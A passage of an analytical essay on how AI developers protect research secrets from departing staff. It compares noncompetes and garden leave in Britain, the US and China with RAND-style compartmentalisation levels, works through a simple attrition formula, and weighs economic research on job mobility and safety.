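### Google DeepMind's noncompetes in Britain

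Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has made some researchers in Britain wait six to 12 months before joining a rival. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the company applied noncompete clauses especially to people on key projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly criticised the practice in March 2025.

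One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year. A long delay can therefore reduce job offers as well as make a person's knowledge out of date. But Zeki's data show that most of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to direct competitors. The data cover staff in all countries and don't include how long anyone waited, so they don't show whether the clauses kept some people from leaving.

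English courts enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. The law sets no maximum length, and employers have no general duty to pay the person while the noncompete lasts. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a court may accept a time-limited noncompete because confidential knowledge can be hard to separate from experience. California's courts treat the same difficulty as a reason to let people move. An English judge could therefore keep Hanna out of a rival's laboratory for several months even if she had taken no files and threatened no misuse.

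### Reform in Britain

British governments have considered restricting noncompetes since 2016 without passing a law, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). In May 2023 a Conservative government promised a three-month limit but lost power before introducing it. Some employers responded to the proposed limit by lengthening notice periods and garden leave, which it would not have covered.

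Britain's Labour government reopened the question of whether to restrict noncompetes in November 2025 with a working paper whose options included a time limit, a ban below a certain salary and a complete ban. The Competition and Markets Authority replied in February 2026. It called noncompetes a "blunt" tool and thought that garden leave, confidentiality agreements and repayment terms might do less harm to mobility, according to Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026). The regulator preferred to ban noncompetes for lower-paid staff and limit their length for everyone else. The Employment Lawyers Association objected that confidentiality agreements are hard to police.

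On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, pledged to legislate so that noncompetes would no longer stop promising start-ups from hiring. The government confirmed the plan in its Autumn Budget and expects to publish details in early 2027. More than 20 start-up founders had asked for the change in a letter, where they also complained about long notice periods and enforced garden leave, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*. An AI developer therefore can't assume it will be able to replace a noncompete with equally long garden leave.

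One of those founders, Alan Chang of the energy company Fuse, waited six months for his chief technology officer, who had originally faced an 18-month noncompete. Chang told The Irish Times that his company would be worth much more if the wait had been one month (*The career costs of non-competes*, 2026). By contrast, most employer clients surveyed by the law firm Mishcon de Reya wanted no change, according to its *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026). The most popular of the government's options was a limit on length, preferably six or 12 months. Founders and employers both have an obvious financial interest in their answers.

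London hedge funds often make portfolio managers wait 18 months to two years before joining a rival. This weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison between AI developers and trading firms, because many trading firms can make a leaver wait until the firm's secrets are out of date, but an AI developer in California can't.

Limits on noncompetes may also make employers more secretive with their own staff. Andrew Czechowski, a lawyer quoted in City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour's non-compete shake-up*, expects employers to use longer garden leave and to share less confidential information with staff they think may resign. Guessing who will resign is unreliable, so an AI developer would do better to base access on what each job requires.

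### Washington, Florida and China

American states are moving in opposite directions on noncompetes. Since 2020, Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, has voided them for employees who earn less than a set amount, but most AI researchers earn more than that and can still be bound. A law passed in 2026, House Bill 1155, will void noncompetes for employees at every level of pay from 30 June 2027. Florida passed a law in 2025 that allows noncompetes of up to four years, after lobbying by the hedge fund Citadel. Most AI insights are likely to lose their value sooner than that, so a four-year term would keep a researcher out of work long after the secret had stopped being useful.

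China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay the person every month while the restriction lasts. Chinese AI developers can therefore use noncompetes to keep departing staff from joining competitors, which California law doesn't allow.

Some Chinese restrictions go beyond employment contracts. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Holding passports makes it harder for employees to travel or take a job abroad, but it doesn't stop them from moving to another Chinese company. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi, which also develops AI models. Holding passports would be an extreme way to protect a training method,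 and nobody has shown that it works.

### Limiting knowledge at RAND's five levels

The alternative to slowing departures is compartmentalisation, which means fewer people know any given secret and could take it with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their framework, and the separation between teams grows stricter from the first of their five security levels to the fifth.

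| Level | What separates teams | Effect on research | Checks on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, once someone has logged in | Very little | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it | Small, mainly extra requests to managers | Security training |
| 3 | Named lists of authorised people, which software enforces | Noticeable, because outsiders get approved summaries | Background screening, behaviour monitoring and spot checks |
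| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Large, with limits on travel, devices and remote work | Surveillance for insider risk and reporting of personal relationships |
| 5 | Separate buildings and separate staff for the most sensitive work | Severe, with no remote work on insights | Government clearance or an equivalent |

RAND illustrates the levels with Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data at a fictional company. She wants to know how well a secret training recipe works with different mixtures of data. With no safeguards, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, she gets a summary through her manager.

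At level 3, someone authorised to see the recipe writes the summary and leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and alerts security staff because these two compartments have never exchanged information. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know whom to ask. Administrators pass on her question, two researchers write the answer in a secure building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

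With each step, Dr Chen knows less when she resigns, but follow-up questions also become harder to answer. Suppose the summary shows that the recipe fails on one kind of data. At level 1 she could look at the settings and perhaps find the cause that afternoon. At level 5 she would have to send another request, and the people answering it might not know enough about her data to spot the cause.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that separating staff is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They don't estimate how much research time would be lost at any level. Their experts disagreed sharply about whether the stricter measures were worthwhile, although those who stressed the benefits mostly accepted that the drawbacks were large, and vice versa. The panel included only one AI researcher, so the team was not well placed to measure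 lost productivity.

The lower levels are easier to justify. At level 2, a developer can keep a recipe within one team without new buildings or encryption systems, and this may account for most of the reduction in how many people know it. The higher levels are mainly meant to stop a capable spy or government from getting around that restriction. They add much less protection against an honest employee who leaves, because she knew only what her job required and didn't try to get around the restriction.

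A developer can also restrict only some of its knowledge. The RAND team suggests, for example, separating current methods from future research plans, and placing tighter limits on who knows about techniques that transfer easily or stay useful for a long time. Hanna could then discuss most of her work freely and keep silent about one unusually valuable method.

### The vetting that higher levels need

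A private company can arrange the background checks that level 3 calls for, but it can't grant the government clearances used at level 5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that US agencies develop screening for AI staff and says this may require exceptions to employment law, like those that already exist for nuclear plants. He also argues that companies will spend too little on security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and one that spends heavily may fall behind competitors that don't.

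In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security. Officials had also discussed barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after companies objected. Level 5 would revive that dispute, because limiting an insight to cleared Americans would exclude many researchers who might improve it.

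For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field should do next. Vetting for access to sensitive AI systems was among the resulting priorities but not among the ten rated most important.

Background checks also do little about ordinary departures. They may reveal debts, a false employment history or links to a foreign intelligence service, but they can't predict that an employee will receive a better offer in two years, and wanting one is no reason to reject a candidate.

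The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project meant to let AI developers reach level 5, the highest level, within three to six months of deciding to do so. But according to the RAND team, secure buildings and cleared staff can take years to arrange, so a developer would have to start well before making that decision. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is the first version of a standard for AI data centres. Better protection for a data centre makes model weights harder to steal, but it can't protect the ideas that engineers remember.

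### A formula for comparing the remedies

A simple calculation shows how much each remedy might help. Let *n* be the number of people who know an insight, *r* the share who leave each year, and *T* its shelf life in years. The expected number of leavers while the insight is still useful is

*n* × *r* × *T*.

Suppose 60 people know a secret that stays useful for six months, and 15% of them leave each year. The expected number who leave while the secret is still useful is 60 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 4.5. All three inputs are invented, although 15% falls between the annual departure rates that SignalFire's retention data imply for Anthropic (about 11%) and OpenAI (about 18%).

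The chance that nobody leaves is about e^(−*nrT*), where e is roughly 2.718. For example, if each of 60 people has about a 7.5% chance of leaving within six months, each has about a 92.5% chance of staying. The chance that all 60 stay is then 0.925^60, or about 1%, which matches the formula's result.

If only eight people know the insight, the expected number who leave falls to 0.6 and the chance that none of them leaves rises to about 55%.

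Garden leave shortens the time in which a departure can help a rival. With three months' leave, anyone who resigns in the last three months of the insight's six-month life arrives too late. This halves the expected number of people from the 60-person group who could leave in time to help a rival, to 2.25.

| People who know | Garden leave | Useful leavers, six-month insight | Chance of none | Useful leavers, two-year insight | Chance of none |
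|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 4.5 | 1% | 18 | Almost zero |
| 60 | Three months | 2.25 | 11% | 15.75 | Almost zero |
| 8 | None | 0.6 | 55% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 8 | Three months | 0.3 | 74% | 2.1 | 12% |

For the six-month insight, three months' leave helps as much as halving the group from 60 people to 30. For the two-year insight, it helps only as much as cutting the group to 52 or 53. Reducing the group has the same proportional effect however long the insight lasts, which is the main argument for compartmentalisation. But even eight people are too many to keep a two-year secret reliably.

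The length of the leave also matters. In the six-month example, six months' leave would remove every useful departure, so DeepMind's longer waits could in principle protect a short-lived insight completely. If a British limit of three months also applied to garden leave, the developer would still have the 2.25 leavers in the table.

Retention pay lowers *r*, the yearly attrition rate. If it cut the rate from 18% to 11%, the expected number of leavers from the 60-person group would fall from 5.4 to 3.3, but at least one departure would still be almost certain. To match the protection of an eight-person group through retention alone, the company would have to cut attrition to 2% a year, which is far below the rate at any developer with published figures.

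Strict secrecy may make people leave, as DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have done. But in the example, limiting the knowledge to eight people instead of 60 cuts the expected number of leavers who have it by a factor of 7.5. Attrition would have to rise by the same factor to cancel the benefit, which would mean losing the equivalent of the whole group in less than a year. Secrecy is more likely to harm the research than to cause that much attrition.

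### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people leave at a steady rate and that each leaver's replacement learns the insight. It also treats everyone in the group as knowing the same amount. In practice, two of the 60 may understand the method thoroughly while the rest know only its name and purpose. Removing 52 people who knew little would reduce the risk by much less than the table indicates.

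The calculation also counts every departure as a loss, although many people who leave will take unrelated jobs or keep the secret. If only one in ten leavers took the insight to a rival and used it, the 60-person group would average 0.45 harmful departures instead of 4.5, with a 64% chance of having none. For a group of eight, that chance would be 94%. Compartmentalisation still helps, but a developer that trusts its former staff has less reason to accept severe restrictions.

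Most importantly, the calculation of the chance that nobody leaves assumes that people decide independently, but AI researchers often follow a respected colleague, join the same start-up, or resign over the same dispute. If the eight people always left together or not at all, the expected number of leavers would still be 0.6, but there would be a 92.5% chance that nobody leaves and a 7.5% chance that everyone does. Losing all eight is much worse than losing one, because the rival gets a complete team and the old employer may have nobody left who can run its own method.

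If only a very small group knows a method, the developer risks losing that knowledge even when people leave independently of one another. A developer that confines a method to three people may struggle to use it after two of them resign. Detailed internal records reduce this risk, but someone could copy them.

The formula covers only departures. Reducing the number of people who know an insight also protects it against careless conversation, stolen passwords and bribery while employees are still at the company, which garden leave does not do. But compartmentalisation can't help with insights that are already widely known inside the company. If 60 people know Hanna's method today, all 60 will still remember it after the access list changes.

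A developer could use both remedies for only some staff. It might limit its few most durable insights to small teams and offer departing members of those teams three to six months of paid leave, while letting other staff move after ordinary notice. This would cost the developer a lot per person but cover few people. The hardest part would be predicting which insights will last, because a method that looks minor today may become the basis of the next model.

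### Does job mobility help innovation?

The most influential argument for mobility comes from Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He argued that Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston, because California's ban on noncompetes let employees carry know-how between companies and into start-ups, so useful ideas spread quickly. Each employer would have preferred to keep its own staff, but all benefited from being able to hire from one another. In Massachusetts, which enforced noncompetes, knowledge stayed inside large firms for longer.

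Gilson offered a historical explanation but didn't test it statistically. The two regions also differed in their universities, investors and industries, any of which might explain part of the result.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested one step of the argument, that Silicon Valley's computer workers change jobs more often, in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They used monthly US survey data from 1994 to 2001 to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given month, roughly 40% above the average of just under 2%. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often, which suggests that state law played a part. But Californians in other industries didn't move more than people in other states, so the law alone can't explain the difference. The study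 didn't measure whether the job changes led to better computers.

Michigan is a cleaner test because it began to allow noncompetes in 1985 apparently by accident, when legislators replaced an old competition law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change. Compared with inventors in states that still banned noncompetes, those in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers. The fall was around twice as large for inventors who specialised in a narrow field. AI researchers are often specialists, so noncompetes might reduce their mobility more than average. However, patent records reveal a move only when the inventor files another patent.

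*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, compares American states that changed their noncompete rules between 1991 and 2014 with states that didn't. A typical move towards stricter enforcement led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years, after weighting each patent by how often later ones cited it. The weighting makes it less likely that the lost patents were worthless.

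Other research finds benefits for existing companies. In *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Jessica Jeffers combined career histories from LinkedIn with changes in state law. Stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements reduced departures and led established companies that depended on skilled staff to invest more, but fewer new companies entered their industries. An AI developer may be more willing to spend heavily on an experiment if the people who run it can't soon take the result to a rival.

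Overall, the evidence favours mobility if the aim is more innovation. But none of these studies concerns frontier AI, where companies keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The studies also count the spread of knowledge as a benefit, while for the developer that loses the knowledge it is a security failure. Whether the public benefits depends on where the knowledge goes. If Hanna helps one American company catch up with another, her old employer loses money but customers may gain. If her method makes it easier to build dangerous systems, more innovation isn't necessarily good.

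Moves between ordinary companies can also make a later leak more likely. Suppose eight people at Hanna's old employer know a method, and she explains it to a rival that shares everything with its 60 researchers. Now 68 people know the method, and her old employer's access list covers only eight of them.

### Leaving as a way to refuse unsafe work

Freedom to leave gives staff some power over what their employer does. A researcher who can find another job in the same field can refuse to work on a system she considers dangerous, and a company that needs her has a reason to listen. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and said his former employer had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. If a noncompete had kept him from similar work for a year, he would have had much more to lose by leaving or speaking out.

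Resigning in protest doesn't necessarily change the employer's decision. Two researchers left DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military work, and Google continued to defend its contracts. A company may even find it easier to continue once its critics have gone. But the threat of many people leaving at once is stronger, and long noncompetes weaken it.

Compartmentalisation affects safety differently, because it can keep staff from noticing problems. Dr Chen may be free to resign, but if she sees only a summary of the training recipe, she may never learn that it makes the model harder to control. Stricter boundaries leave fewer people able to judge the whole system. A developer that compartmentalises therefore needs some safety staff who can look across compartments, and these people will know more secrets than almost anyone else when they leave.

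The main reply to the argument for mobility is that mobility may speed up a race between developers. A developer with a secure lead can spend three months on extra tests, but one that expects departing staff to give its methods to a rival may release its model sooner. When methods spread faster, more companies can also build the most capable systems, and some of those companies may be less careful.

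This reply depends on what a leading developer would do with its advantage. Secrecy gives the developer time for safety work but doesn't ensure that it uses the time well. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, became both a source of safety research and another competitor. Nobody can know what would have happened if noncompetes had kept the founders from starting it, so either side can cite the case.

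Garden leave can address some of these concerns if it restricts only competing work. A researcher who resigns because she thinks a model is unsafe could then start immediately at a university, a regulator or a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, while drawing her old salary. She would have to keep technical secrets, but she wouldn't have to choose between staying on the project and spending six months out of the field.
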